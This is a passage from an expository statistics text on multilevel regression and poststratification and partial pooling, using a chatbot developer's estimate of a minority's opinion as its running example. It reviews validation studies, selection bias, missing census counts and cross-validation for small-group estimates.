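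The break-even distance is √(2*A* + *V*), or about 15 points in this example. Pooling helps a group whose true value is closer to its prediction than that, and harms a group whose true value is further away. If deviations follow a bell curve, pooling helps about 93% of groups and harms the rest. About one group in eighty is 20 or more points from its prediction, so a developer with several hundred groups should expect a few. The survey can't reliably identify them, because a group with unusual opinions looks much like an ordinary group whose 25 respondents happened to be unusual.

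The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of respondents, always with 30% agreeing and a prediction of 50%. Errors are in percentage points.

| People asked | Weight on their answers | Pooled estimate | Typical pooled error over all such groups | Pooled error if the group is truly at 30% | Error of the direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 8.0 | 20.0 | no estimate |
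| 12 | 0.27 | 45% | 6.8 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| 25 | 0.43 | 41% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 35% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 32% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

With 400 respondents, the choice of method hardly matters. With seven or fewer, pooling would help even the group that is 20 points from its prediction, because the direct estimate is so erratic with that few people. Pooling does the most harm between these sizes, where a group has enough respondents to show that it differs from its prediction but too few to outweigh the model.

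Under the veto rule described earlier, any group with less than 40% support can block a chatbot's default. If true support in the group of 25 is 30%, the direct estimate falls below 40% in about 86% of surveys, but the pooled estimate does so in only about 37%. Pooled estimates also vary too little across groups. In this example, true values scatter around the predictions by 8 points, pooled estimates by only 5.3 and direct estimates by 12.2. Among many groups, the lowest pooled estimate will therefore tend to be higher than the lowest true value, and the lowest direct estimate will tend to be lower.

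The model's uncertainty interval doesn't give much protection either. It extends about 12 points either side of the estimate and, as intended, contains the true opinion 95% of the time across all groups. But for a group whose true opinion is 20 points from its prediction, it does so only about 55% of the time.

### From group averages to individual answers

The Fay-Herriot model works with one average per group. In an opinion survey, each respondent belongs to several groups at once, such as those for age, education and region, and usually answers yes or no. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, applied partial pooling to individual answers and combined it with poststratification. This let them divide the population into many more cells than older methods allowed. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel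 Estimation with Poststratification*, used the approach to estimate opinion in each state from national polls for the 1988 and 1992 US elections. Both teams compared their estimates with the state election results.

The tutorial *Introduction to MRP* works through a later example, using 5,000 respondents to a 2018 survey. The question was whether employers should be allowed to decline to cover abortion in their insurance plans. Leaving out some terms for combinations of traits, the regression is:

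log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *c* × *male* + *a*(ethnicity) + *a*(age) + *a*(education) + *a*(state)

Here *p* is the probability that a person with given traits supports the proposal. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale that keeps *p* between 0 and 1 whatever the terms on the right add up to. The baseline is *b*, and *c* is the difference between men and women. Each *a* adjusts for belonging to one category, such as being Black or living in Ohio.

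An ordinary regression would estimate each adjustment separately. The multilevel version treats the adjustments for a trait as draws from a common bell curve:

*a*(ethnicity) ~ normal(0, *σ*)

The standard deviation *σ*, which the model estimates from the data, plays the same role as the square root of *A* in the Fay-Herriot model. If ethnic groups differ little in their answers, *σ* is small and the model pulls every ethnic adjustment strongly towards zero. The pull is also stronger for a category with few respondents. *Introduction to MRP* gives the example of a survey that reached only ten Hispanic people, none of whom supported the proposal. An ordinary regression would give Hispanic people an adjustment of minus infinity and estimate their support at zero everywhere. With partial pooling, the adjustment is negative but moderate.

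States get more help, because the model knows something about each of them apart from its respondents:

*a*(state) = *r*(region) + *g* × *R* + *u*(state)

*R* is the state's Republican vote share in 2016, *g* is the effect of that share, *r* is an adjustment for the region, and *u* is the remainder, which the model pools towards zero. If the survey reached nobody in Wyoming, there are no data from the state to estimate *u*, but the model still uses Wyoming's region and vote share to place it among similar states.

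For a woman in a Midwestern state that gave Republicans half its vote, the fitted model adds the baseline of −1.2, the vote-share term of 1.6 × 0.5 and the adjustment of −0.15 for women, which gives −0.55. If she is Black, a further −0.28 brings the sum to −0.83, which corresponds to 30% support. If she is white, the adjustment is +0.15, which brings the sum to −0.40 and support to 40%. These figures leave out age, education and the state's own remainder. The model estimates its terms from thousands of answers, most of them from people who differ from her in some respect, so it can make a prediction for a cell that the survey missed.

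A developer who asks how chatbots should portray surgeons and judges can fit the same kind of regression, but it is hard to find a predictor as informative as the vote share because no region has voted on the question. Past votes may still help somewhat if opinions about AI follow party lines.

### Adding up the cells

The regression gives a predicted level of support for each cell, and the census gives the number of people in it. Support in any group is the average over its cells, weighted by population:

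estimate = ∑ *N*ⱼ*p*ⱼ / ∑ *N*ⱼ

*N*ⱼ is the number of people in cell *j*, *p*ⱼ is the model's estimate for that cell, and each sum runs over all the cells in the group, or every cell in the country for a national estimate. In the abortion example, 50 states, six age bands, two sexes, four ethnic categories and five levels of education make 12,000 cells, more than twice the number of respondents. One cell contains the 23,948 white men in Alabama aged 18 to 29 who had not finished high school.

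Seven of the twelve respondents from the developer's minority prefer the more equal portrayal. A simplified table for this minority, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Cell | People in the population | Asked | Prefer the more equal portrayal | Modelled support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 10,000 | 6 | 5 | 64% |
| Under 40, no degree | 30,000 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 40 and over, degree | 10,000 | 3 | 1 | 52% |
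| 40 and over, no degree | 50,000 | 0 | none asked | 41% |

Modelled support is 47% when weighted by population, compared with a direct estimate of 58%. Most of the difference comes from weighting by population counts, because young graduates are half of the respondents but a tenth of the minority. Averaging the four modelled figures in the sample's proportions instead would give 57.5%.

Half of the minority are older people without degrees, and the survey asked none of them. The model extrapolates their 41% from younger and better-educated members of the minority and from older people without degrees in the rest of the country. If the true figure for that cell is 30%, the estimate for the whole minority should be about 42%. Simple poststratification, which averages the direct estimates, could not have produced an estimate for the minority because that cell has no responses. MRP fills the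 cell with an estimate that looks just like the others in the table.

MRP may change little when estimating the opinion of a whole country. In the abortion example, MRP put national support at 43.3%, compared with 43.1% for the raw average of the same 5,000 answers and 43.4% for the full survey of almost 60,000 people. The sample was already close to representative, so the modelling mattered mainly for small states and subgroups.

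### Who answers, and why

MRP can correct for a sample with too many graduates, but only if the graduates who answered hold similar opinions to the graduates who did not. Within each cell of people with the same recorded traits, the distribution of answers must be the same in the survey as in the population. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption invariance.

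Suppose that in every cell, people who favour the more equal portrayal are twice as likely to answer as people who oppose it. A cell that is truly at 50% then appears to be at 67%, and one at 30% appears to be at 46%. The apparent odds of support double in every cell, which raises the baseline *b* on the log-odds scale. The regression fits these answers as well as it would fit answers from a representative sample, so no check of its fit can reveal the problem. Every group's estimate is too high, and this kind of shared error does the most harm to a majority vote.

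Larger samples don't help. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, review a formula for the error of a simple survey average:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

In this formula, *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and holding the opinion, *f* is the fraction of the population that answers, and *σ* is now the standard deviation of opinion in the population. If 3 million people out of 300 million answer and the correlation is only 0.005, the survey is about as accurate as a random sample of 400. For an evenly divided question, the error is about 2.5 percentage points. MRP removes the part of the correlation that the predictors account for. For example, if young graduates are more likely to answer and also more likely to support the proposal, dividing people into cells by age and education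 corrects for this. Any correlation that remains among people in the same cell still biases the estimate.

No survey can measure that remainder from its own answers, because it concerns people who did not answer. Comparisons with election results and health records have exposed some large failures, described in later sections. In a survey about AI, interest in the technology is an obvious possible cause. Enthusiasts may be more willing to answer questions about chatbots, and censuses don't record how many enthusiasts there are.

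### Choosing the predictors

Weak predictors take away most of the benefit of modelling, even when the model accounts for them correctly. If the predictors are weak, groups scatter widely around their predictions. Ideally, the estimate of *A* would then be large, which would put more weight on each group's own answers. In the example of the 25 respondents, a typical deviation of 15 points instead of 8 would raise the weight on their answers to 0.73. The estimate would then be close to 35%, but its typical error would be 7.8 points, not much better than the 9.2 points from using their answers alone.

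It is worse for the model to underestimate how much groups differ. If it put the typical deviation at 3 points, the weight on the 25 answers would drop to 0.10 and the estimate would rise to 48%, almost as if nobody in the group had been asked. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, found that this problem explained an earlier report that MRP did worse than other methods. When Si repeated the analysis, the predictors were only weakly related to the outcome, and the model underestimated the variation between cells and pulled their estimates too far towards the overall mean.

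Si recommends giving priority to variables that predict the opinion, and then to variables that predict willingness to answer. Variables that predict the opinion reduce both bias and variance, while those that predict only who answers reduce bias but not necessarily variance. Si also suggests estimating each cell's probability of being in the sample and adding it to the regression as a predictor. If people in hard-to-reach cells tend to hold different opinions, the model can then capture this difference even if the analyst has left out an important combination of traits.

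The averaging should also cover every cell in the population, including those with no respondents. In simulations, Si drew samples of 1,000 people with internet access, favouring young people, to estimate averages for a population that was only 65% online. Even with a correct regression, averaging only over the cells in the sample produced estimates that looked stable but whose uncertainty intervals too often missed the true value, because the missing cells were systematically different. Averaging over predictions for all the cells worked much better. But the simulations gave the model the right predictors, which nobody can guarantee for a new question.

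Each added predictor also multiplies the number of cells, leaving fewer respondents in each. The traditional remedy is to merge small cells, which reduces variance but increases bias. Partial pooling has a similar effect, but its strength depends on how many respondents a cell has. The estimate relies mostly on the cell's own respondents when there are many of them, and hardly at all when the cell is nearly empty.

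### When the population counts are missing

An analyst can only poststratify on traits that both the survey and the census record, in matching categories. The abortion survey recorded religion, but the US census does not, so the analysts had to leave it out. The survey also included "Middle Eastern" as an ethnicity, but the census data had no such category, so the analysts moved those respondents into "Other". The French census doesn't record ethnicity. A minority whose opinion a developer wants to estimate may therefore have no cells of its own, even if the survey carefully recorded who belongs to it.

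More often, the census publishes counts for individual traits but not for their combinations. It may report how many people in a district have a degree and how many are over 60, but withhold the number of over-60s with a degree to protect privacy. Analysts usually fill in the combinations by assumption. They may treat the traits as statistically independent, or take the pattern of combinations from a survey and adjust it until its totals match the published ones, which is called raking. Raking assumes that traits go together in the population as they do in the survey, and usually that this pattern is the same in every region.

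*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) proposes leaving the combinations unknown and calculating the lowest and highest estimates that the published totals allow. Suppose 40% of a group have degrees and 30% vote for a party, but nobody knows how many of the party's voters have degrees. A model puts support for a proposal at 80% among graduates who vote for the party, 50% among other graduates, 40% among the party's other voters and 30% among everybody else. The totals then allow any estimate of the group's support from 41%, if none of the party's voters are graduates, to 47%, if all of them are. Assuming that having a degree and voting for the party are independent gives 43.4%.

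Those bounds are six points apart because the model lets a degree matter more among the party's voters than among other people. If the model put support at 60% among graduates who vote for the party, a degree would always add 20 points and voting for the party would always add 10, so the estimate would be 41% however much the two groups overlapped. Marbach observed the same effect in Swiss data from four referendums and 26 cantons, after combining census tables of age, sex and education with each canton's party vote shares. The bounds were narrow compared with the differences between cantons, and in three of the four referendums even the least accurate estimates within them were more accurate than MRP estimates that averaged over the census variables alone. But the regression had no interactions between party and the other traits, and when Marbach added them, the bounds widened substantially.

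So narrow bounds can mean that the missing counts don't matter, or that the model is built on the assumption that they don't. The second possibility is a particular concern with minorities, because age or education may be related to opinion differently in a minority than in the majority, and the model may need interactions to capture that. Bounds are still useful for a decision with a threshold. If the whole range for a group lies below 40%, the missing counts cannot change whether the group blocks the default. The range covers only uncertainty about the counts, but Marbach also calculates a wider one that includes the survey's sampling error.

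Analysts who want a single estimate can instead model the counts and include their uncertainty in the result. Pitts, Yomogida and colleagues, in *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Using Margins of Poststratifiers*, needed this for a survey of 504 people with HIV in and around New York City, because confidentiality rules kept the full population table from the public. They warn that treating raked counts as exact makes the intervals too narrow. So they generate 1,000 plausible versions of the survey's cell counts, rake each version to the known totals and pair it with one of 1,000 draws of the opinion estimates. The spread of the 1,000 results reflects uncertainty in both the counts and the opinion estimates.

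Sometimes even a trait's population total is unknown. *Embedded multilevel regression and poststratification* (Li and Si, 2022) estimates how many New Yorkers often worried about running out of food. Whether people had visited a food agency in the past year was a good predictor, but no census counts such visits. Embedded MRP uses the survey to model how visiting relates to age, income and other known traits, constructs many synthetic populations from that model, and averages the modelled outcomes over them.

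In Li and Si's simulations, ordinary MRP was off by at least 3.3 points for groups defined partly by the trait the census did not count, and its 95% intervals almost never contained the truth. The embedded versions were off by at most 1.1 points for these groups, and their intervals contained the truth at least 87% of the time. The two approaches gave similar results for groups defined only by traits the census did count. The New York estimates followed the same pattern. Figures for whole income groups barely changed, but among people with incomes below $35,000, about 25% of those who had visited a food agency were short of food, compared with 11% of the rest.

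Embedded MRP assumes that, among people with the same known traits, the uncounted trait does not affect who ends up in the sample. That assumption is doubtful for the New York data, because interviewers found 226 of the 2,228 respondents at food agencies. A developer adjusting for enthusiasm about AI would face a similar problem. The survey could measure enthusiasm, but if enthusiasts are more likely to answer, it would overstate their share of every cell.

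### Whose answers the estimate depends on

In the Fay-Herriot example, a formula gives the exact weight of the group's own answers, 0.43. A multilevel logistic regression has no such formula, and an estimate for one minority may depend on thousands of respondents in ways that are hard to trace. Giordano and colleagues approximate the weights by calculating how much the final estimate would move if one respondent's answer changed very slightly. They do this from the output of the fitted model, without refitting it. Adding up the weights of a group's respondents shows how much that group contributes.

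One of their examples estimates support for same-sex marriage in California from five national polls taken in 2004, with 6,341 respondents. Average support in the polls was 33%. MRP put California at 46%, whereas weighting the same respondents to match California's age, sex, race and education gave 35%. The equivalent weights help explain the gap. MRP relied heavily on the Californians in the sample, while the weighting method ignored where people lived.

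Some of the weights were negative, especially for states in the Midwest. If more people there had supported same-sex marriage, the estimate for California would have gone down. This can happen because the model predicts a state's opinion partly from its religious make-up and its 2004 vote for John Kerry, the Democratic candidate. Greater support in conservative states would weaken the apparent link between voting Democratic and supporting same-sex marriage, and that link raises California's estimate. When Giordano and colleagues estimated opinion in Missouri instead, California's contribution was negative.

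The developer can use the combined weight of the minority's twelve respondents to judge how much their answers affect the estimate. If that weight is close to zero, the estimate would be nearly the same whatever those twelve people had said, so presenting it as the minority's opinion is misleading. A larger weight means that their answers do affect the estimate, but not that the estimate is accurate.

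The weights can also suggest where a model needs checking. A second example used a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, of whom 46% had kept their surname. MRP estimated the national share at 29%. The weights showed that the model had not correctly balanced the share of women who had married recently and had postgraduate education, a group in which 56% of respondents had kept their name. Yet the model's predictions for these women were right on average, and adding this combination of traits to the regression hardly changed the national estimate. Giordano and colleagues stress that even a correct model can produce this kind of imbalance.

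The weights describe how small changes in the answers affect the estimates, and they may predict the effect of large changes poorly. When the researchers altered many answers at once, the weights predicted the new estimates well in the surname survey but badly in the same-sex marriage polls. A developer who wants to know what the model would estimate if the minority's respondents had answered very differently should change those answers and refit the model.

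## How accurate estimates for small groups are, and how that is tested

Researchers test MRP by treating a very large survey as if it were the whole population. Suppose 30,000 people have answered a question. A researcher takes their average in each US state as the true opinion there, then draws 1,500 of them at random and fits the model to those 1,500 answers alone. The researcher compares the model's estimate for each state with the average from all 30,000, and repeats the draw several hundred times to see how much the results vary from sample to sample. Comparing the model's estimates with the simple state averages from the same draws shows how much the modelling improves accuracy, if at all.

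According to Auslen (2024), in *Improving Subnational Opinion Estimation from Cluster-Sampled Polls*, MRP's reputation is based mainly on tests in American states and legislative districts, with some in Europe. Political scientists tested estimates for places because they wanted to know whether politicians act on their constituents' opinions. A developer who wants to estimate the opinion of an ethnic minority has to judge how well the results apply to a group that isn't defined by where its members live.

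### From two questions to eighty-nine

*How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?* (Lax and Phillips, 2009) made the first systematic comparison of MRP with direct estimates, using more than 100 surveys on gay rights and data from the 1988 presidential election. Both methods worked well with large samples. With smaller samples, the direct estimates became much less accurate, while the MRP estimates became only slightly less accurate. Lax and Phillips concluded that a single national sample of about 1,400 people could give respectable estimates for every state.

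Warshaw and Rodden (2010), in *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?*, studied smaller areas and more issues. They merged three surveys with over 100,000 respondents in total and used six questions, on same-sex marriage, abortion, the environment, the minimum wage, social security and stem cell research. They treated about three quarters of the answers as the true opinion and drew 500 samples of each size from the rest. The table gives their results for same-sex marriage.

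| | Congressional districts | State senate districts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of districts | 436 | 1,942 |
| Smallest national sample | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Average respondents per district in that sample | 6 | 3 |
| Correlation of MRP with the "true" values, at every sample size | at least 0.75 | at least 0.65 |
| How often MRP was closer than the direct estimate, smallest sample | 81% | 80% |
| The same, with a sample of 30,000 | 57% | 66% |

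For congressional districts, MRP had a smaller average error with 2,500 respondents than the direct estimates had with 30,000. The two methods converged only in districts with more than about 120 respondents. Warshaw and Rodden also compared estimates from about 17,000 respondents with referendum results on same-sex marriage in five states. In state senate districts, MRP was off by an average of 6.6 points and the direct estimates by 10.2.

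The "truth" in this kind of test is itself an estimate. Warshaw and Rodden had about 85,000 answers on same-sex marriage, or about 195 per congressional district and only 44 per state senate district. An average based on 44 answers has a standard error of 7 or 8 points. Some of the apparent error therefore comes from the survey averages used as the truth, which makes every method look less accurate than it is.

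Results from two questions, or even six, are weak evidence of how well MRP will do on the next one. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, repeated the test on 89 policy questions, each with at least 25,000 answers. They drew 200 samples of 1,500 people for each question and fitted the same model every time. Its predictors were age, education, sex and race, plus each state's Republican vote share and its share of evangelical Protestants and Mormons. The average correlation between estimated and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56, and was below 0.50 for 33 questions. At the median, the estimates account for less than a third of the variation between states.

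Lax and Phillips, with Yair Ghitza, objected in *Mister P* (2013) that the state averages used as truth were too noisy to justify such a harsh verdict. They put the reliability of those averages at around 0.8 in one of the large surveys, and argued that the real correlations would be about a third higher. That increase seems too large. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the reliability, which adds 12% and raises the median from 0.56 to 0.63. Adding a third would raise it to 0.75. With either adjustment, the correlations for the worst questions stay close to zero. Buttice and Highton (2013) replied a few days later, repeating that MRP's performance varies a great deal and that an analyst with one national sample can't easily tell a good set of estimates from a bad one.

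Their paper also reports the average error as a fraction of the standard deviation of true opinion across states. For comparison, giving every state the national average would produce a ratio of about 0.8 if state opinion follows a bell curve. MRP's ratio was above 0.75 on nearly half of the 89 questions, so on those questions it was at best slightly better than using the national average. On the worst question its ratio was 1.18, which is considerably worse.

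These figures look less alarming in percentage points. MRP did best on 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, where the correlation averaged 0.81 and the error ratio 0.49. On the other questions, the correlation averaged 0.51 and the error ratio 0.75. But states disagree more on the 13 questions, where differences between states made up 2.4% of the variation in answers, compared with 0.9% on the rest. If a question divides the country evenly, those shares correspond to standard deviations across states of about 7.7 and 4.7 points. Multiplying each by its error ratio gives a typical error of a little under 4 points in both cases.

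This conversion is rough, because it combines averages over many questions, but it suggests that MRP was about equally accurate on both sets of issues. An error of 4 points distorts a ranking of states more when the states differ by only 5 points. Whether the estimates are good enough therefore depends on the rule that uses them. If a developer only needs to know whether support in each group exceeds 40%, an error of 4 points is tolerable for any group that isn't close to that threshold. But if the developer wants to know which groups object most strongly, estimates with a correlation of 0.51 will often identify the wrong ones.

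### Predictors that know something about the group

Buttice and Highton traced most of the differences in accuracy between questions to how well the state-level predictors tracked opinion and how much opinion differed between states. To separate the two factors, they simulated a population and varied each factor across the range they had seen in real surveys. Weak predictors explained 5% of the differences in opinion between states, and strong ones explained 82%.

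| State-level predictors | Differences between states | Average correlation with truth | Error relative to the spread of states | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | 0.17 | 0.92 | 85% |
| Weak | Large | 0.61 | 0.62 | 80% |
| Strong | Small | 0.66 | 0.67 | 91% |
| Strong | Large | 0.87 | 0.42 | 79% |

The predictors matter so much because most states have few respondents. In a random sample of 1,500 Americans, the expected number of respondents is below 20 in each of 25 states, so under partial pooling their estimates depend largely on the predictors.

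An analyst cannot reliably tell from the intervals which row applies. Coverage was lowest in the row with the most accurate estimates, where only 28% of states had coverage between 85% and 95%. Buttice and Highton calculated the intervals by resampling the survey, which captures sampling variation but not the bias that pooling adds.

Warshaw and Rodden reached a similar conclusion about predictors by fitting simpler versions of their model to samples of 5,000. A version with only respondents' sex, race and education usually did better than the direct estimates. Pooling districts without using any information about them brought modest and inconsistent gains. Adding facts about the districts and states, such as average income and the share of evangelicals, brought a large and consistent improvement. With those facts included, respondents' own traits usually added less.

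A single good predictor can even do as well as the survey. A district's presidential vote correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 with its opinion on the issues Warshaw and Rodden studied. They left past votes out of their model so that other researchers could use the estimates to study elections. On the minimum wage and social security, the vote alone tracked district opinion slightly better than MRP did until the sample reached 30,000. But the vote alone could only rank districts, not estimate what percentage of each one wants a higher minimum wage.

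This is discouraging for demographic minorities. A model can learn from fifty states how opinion on an issue rises or falls with the Republican vote, but six ethnic groups are too few to learn any such relationship, so it can't place a minority among similar groups as it places Wyoming among similar states. It has to rely on the answers of the minority's own members and on what their age, education and region predict. Buttice and Highton found that how strongly such individual traits predicted opinion hardly affected the accuracy of state estimates. That may be because states have fairly similar mixes of people, and a developer can infer little from it about groups defined by such traits.

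Adding respondents improves the estimates, but it takes many more of them. Buttice and Highton saw hardly any improvement with samples of 3,000. With 10,000, the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.75, and the weakest questions gained most. Where existing surveys have asked about the same subject, analysts can combine them, as Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2013) did to estimate policy preferences in every state, legislative district and large city. There are rarely enough earlier surveys about how a chatbot should behave to do this. Dropping the model doesn't solve the problem either, because direct estimates from the same samples tended to do worse on the questions where MRP did badly.

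### Interactions and clusters

Sometimes the model has the right predictors but combines them wrongly. The basic MRP regression assumes that a degree shifts opinion by the same amount in every ethnic group. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of other people in the majority support a proposal, while in a minority 40% of graduates and 60% of other people support it. Four fifths of the minority have no degree, so its true support is 56%, but half of its members in the survey are graduates, so the direct estimate is about 50%.

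The model's estimate of the effect of education comes almost entirely from the majority. The model matches the minority's sample average of 50% by predicting 60% for minority graduates and 40% for other members of the minority, which reverses the true pattern. Poststratification then corrects for the surplus of graduates in the sample and lowers the estimate to 44%. This adjustment was supposed to remove a bias of 6 points but instead doubles it to 12. More respondents with the same mix of education wouldn't help unless the model also allowed the effect of a degree to differ between groups.

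Analysts call a model with many such terms "deep". Auslen credits Ghitza and Gelman's 2013 work and a more recent paper by Goplerud with showing that deep models can improve the estimates. The average gains seem small. Auslen says they are about as large as the gains from a method Auslen developed, which reduced the average error for states by 2% or 3%. An average over states could still hide a large gain for one unusual minority, as in the example above. But estimating an interaction requires data from respondents, and twelve people provide little information about how education relates to opinion in their group.

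Auslen studies how pollsters find their respondents. To save on travel, many face-to-face surveys use cluster sampling, which means picking a limited number of neighbourhoods and interviewing several people in each. The resulting sample can represent a single state very badly even when it represents the country well. Auslen gives the example of a September 1980 Gallup poll that asked 1,602 Americans about a ban on abortion. It included five people in Utah, apparently all from one neighbourhood in a medium-sized city. Two of them answered the question, and both opposed a ban. MRP estimates from this poll put Utah as the state most opposed to a ban, which is hardly believable, and showed surprisingly little opposition to a ban in liberal states of the Northeast.

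Partial pooling should give two answers little weight, so Utah's respondents probably weren't the whole problem. Many other states also depended on a few neighbourhoods, which would have distorted the model's estimates of how opinion varies with region, religion and party. Auslen's remedy adds to the model the types of place from which the pollster drew its clusters, so that answers from a small city in Utah also inform the estimates for similar cities elsewhere. Merging several polls also helps, but only if they add new neighbourhoods, because extra interviews in the same ones do little.

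A developer can create the same problem by recruiting members of a minority through one community organisation or online forum. Under a standard formula, if *m* people come from one cluster and the correlation between their answers is *r*, they provide as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) people chosen independently. With a correlation of only 0.1, twelve people from one forum provide less information than six people chosen independently. The formula assumes that the forum was chosen at random from many, so it doesn't account for any bias from choosing an untypical one.

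### Samples of volunteers

In the large-survey test, the small sample and the results treated as the truth come from the same pool of respondents. People who never answer surveys are missing from both, so the test measures how accurately a model estimates opinion from few answers but can't detect selection bias. Detecting that bias requires a benchmark from outside the survey.

Hoover and Dehghani (2019), in *The Big, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested estimates of the number of Catholics in each US county against counts from the 2010 US Religious Census. They made the estimates from data collected by Project Implicit, a research project on unconscious bias whose large samples are neither random nor representative. Earlier studies of random samples had found that MRP's advantage over direct estimates fades as the sample grows, but Hoover and Dehghani found that with unrepresentative samples MRP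 can improve accuracy at any sample size. The choice of method also affected the conclusions researchers would draw, because the relationship between a county's racial bias and its vote for Barack Obama in 2008 depended on how the bias was estimated.

The most useful comparison for demographic groups is Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls*. Online opt-in polls recruit volunteers instead of drawing people at random. Pollsters usually correct them by raking, which means weighting respondents on one trait after another until the sample matches the population. Pew took four measures with known national values on which its opt-in samples were least accurate: voting in 2012, voting in 2014, volunteering and using a tablet. It adjusted samples of 2,000 people with MRP and with raking, using the same demographic and political variables for each.

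MRP and raking removed the same amount of bias for the whole country. For Hispanic Americans, MRP removed more bias on all four measures: 12 points more for voting in 2012, 11 for voting in 2014, and 6 each for volunteering and tablet use. MRP was also more accurate for college graduates, but raking was more accurate for white people and for people with a high school education or less.

Most of the difference between raking and MRP for Hispanic voters came from voter registration. Before any adjustment, registered voters were over-represented by 17 points in the whole sample and by 36 points among Hispanic respondents. Raking corrected the total but left the share of registered voters among Hispanic respondents 14 points too high. MRP's population table counted registered Hispanic adults separately, so averaging over its cells corrected that share. When Pew raked on registration within each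 ethnic group, the results came much closer to MRP's. Researchers estimating a small group's opinions should therefore match the sample to the population within that group, whichever method they use.

MRP also gave narrower intervals for subgroups. For Hispanic turnout in 2012, its interval was about ±4 points, compared with ±7 for raking. Tripling the number of Hispanic respondents would have narrowed raking's interval by roughly as much. But registration predicts voting unusually well, because almost nobody can vote without it. No fact about a person predicts what they want from a chatbot that well, so the gains there would probably be smaller. Pew stresses that the choice of variables matters more than the method of adjustment.

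### Predicting people is not the same as predicting groups

An analyst with several candidate models and no outside benchmark would normally choose between them by cross-validation. In the leave-one-out form, the analyst fits each model to all but one respondent's answers, checks how well it predicts the missing answer, repeats this for every respondent, and chooses the model with the best average score. This is a good way to find the model that best predicts individuals, but that model may not give the best estimate for the group.

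The next table shows how the two can differ. A group has four equal-sized cells, and two models estimate support in each cell.

| Cell | True support | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 38% |
| 2 | 45% | 48% | 37% |
| 3 | 55% | 58% | 61% |
| 4 | 70% | 73% | 64% |
| Whole group | 50% | 53% | 50% |

Model A's estimates are off by 3 points in every cell, while model B's are off by 6 or 8. Model A also predicts individuals better. But its estimates for the cells are all too high, so their average is also 3 points too high, whereas model B's errors cancel out when averaged. Model A is therefore better for a developer who needs a separate estimate for each of the four cells, and model B is better for one who needs only the group's average.

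In a cautionary paper on choosing MRP models by cross-validation, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) showed by simulation that this happens for a systematic reason. A model that leaves out a trait that predicts both opinion and who answers, as enthusiasm for AI may, gives a biased estimate for the whole population. If the omitted trait predicts opinion just as well but has little to do with who answers, as may be true of political leaning, the estimate is only less precise.

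The two traits are equally useful for predicting individuals in the sample, so leave-one-out scores don't favour the one that prevents bias. Kuh and colleagues also weighted the scores to match the respondents to the population, but this didn't solve the problem. Both the weighted and unweighted scores correctly identified the best and worst models but ranked the others in the wrong order. The best model also differed between small groups, so a model chosen for the whole survey may be the wrong choice for a minority.

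Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2023), in *Scoring multilevel regression and postratification based population and subpopulation estimates*, proposed scoring the group estimate directly. If *N*ⱼ is the population of cell *j*, *p*ⱼ the model's estimate and *t*ⱼ the true support, the score is:

group score = (∑ *N*ⱼ(*p*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ) / ∑ *N*ⱼ)²

The group score adds the cells' errors and then squares the total, so positive and negative errors can cancel. The usual score prevents this by squaring each error before adding. In the table, model A scores 9 on both, while model B scores 50 on the usual score and 0 on the group score. Kennedy and colleagues also give a version that scores the model's whole range of uncertainty instead of a single estimate.

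Outside a simulation nobody knows *t*ⱼ, so Kennedy and colleagues replace it with the average answer of the cell's respondents. They tested this on a simulated population of 20,000 with samples of 1,000. The new score still ranked models that included the bias-preventing trait above models that left it out, but it made all the models look more accurate than they were, because it checked them against the same answers used to fit them. They therefore hide one cell at a time and predict it from the others, and for cells without respondents they compare the model with a fuller reference model. The resulting scores rank the models correctly but still understate the error. They are enough for choosing a model, but not for justifying the use of modelled opinions in place of asked ones, which requires knowing how large the error is.

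An October 2025 post in the blog series *Survey Statistics* explains why this is hard to fix. Replacing the truth with cell averages amounts to comparing MRP with simple poststratification, the method MRP is meant to improve on. The comparison also needs respondents in every cell. If an analyst hides a fifth of the sample at a time, each cell needs at least five respondents, but the developer's minority has only two people for each combination of sex and age band. The approach also assumes that everyone in a cell was equally likely to be sampled, which is plausible only for narrowly defined cells, and those have few respondents and unstable averages.

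The problem was still open in April 2026, when *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, discussed borrowing a method from conventional surveys. When hiding answers to test a model, the method hides whole clusters of people together. Otherwise the model predicts the hidden answers from those of people in the same cluster, which understates its error and favours needlessly complicated models. However, the method assumes a random sample, and MRP users often have volunteers. The post also notes that noise in cross-validation can obscure the differences between models.

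For the two models in the table, with answers coded 0 or 1, the average squared error in predicting a person's answer is 0.230 for model A and 0.234 for model B. The scores are close because most of the error comes from the unpredictability of individuals, which no estimate for a cell can remove. An analyst would need about 1,300 hidden answers from this one group to tell the models apart with the usual 95% confidence, and would then choose model A, which is worse at estimating the group's average.

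### Checking estimates without a known answer

A model's estimate for a group can be checked against a direct estimate from its members' answers, but a single small group has too few respondents for this to work. If the model's estimate is 7 points too high, the gap exceeds the direct estimate's margin of error only once about 200 members have answered. In the first section's example, where the model also had a bias of 7 points, the direct estimate became more accurate than the model's at 44 respondents. The developer would therefore have good reason to drop the model long before they could show that it was biased.

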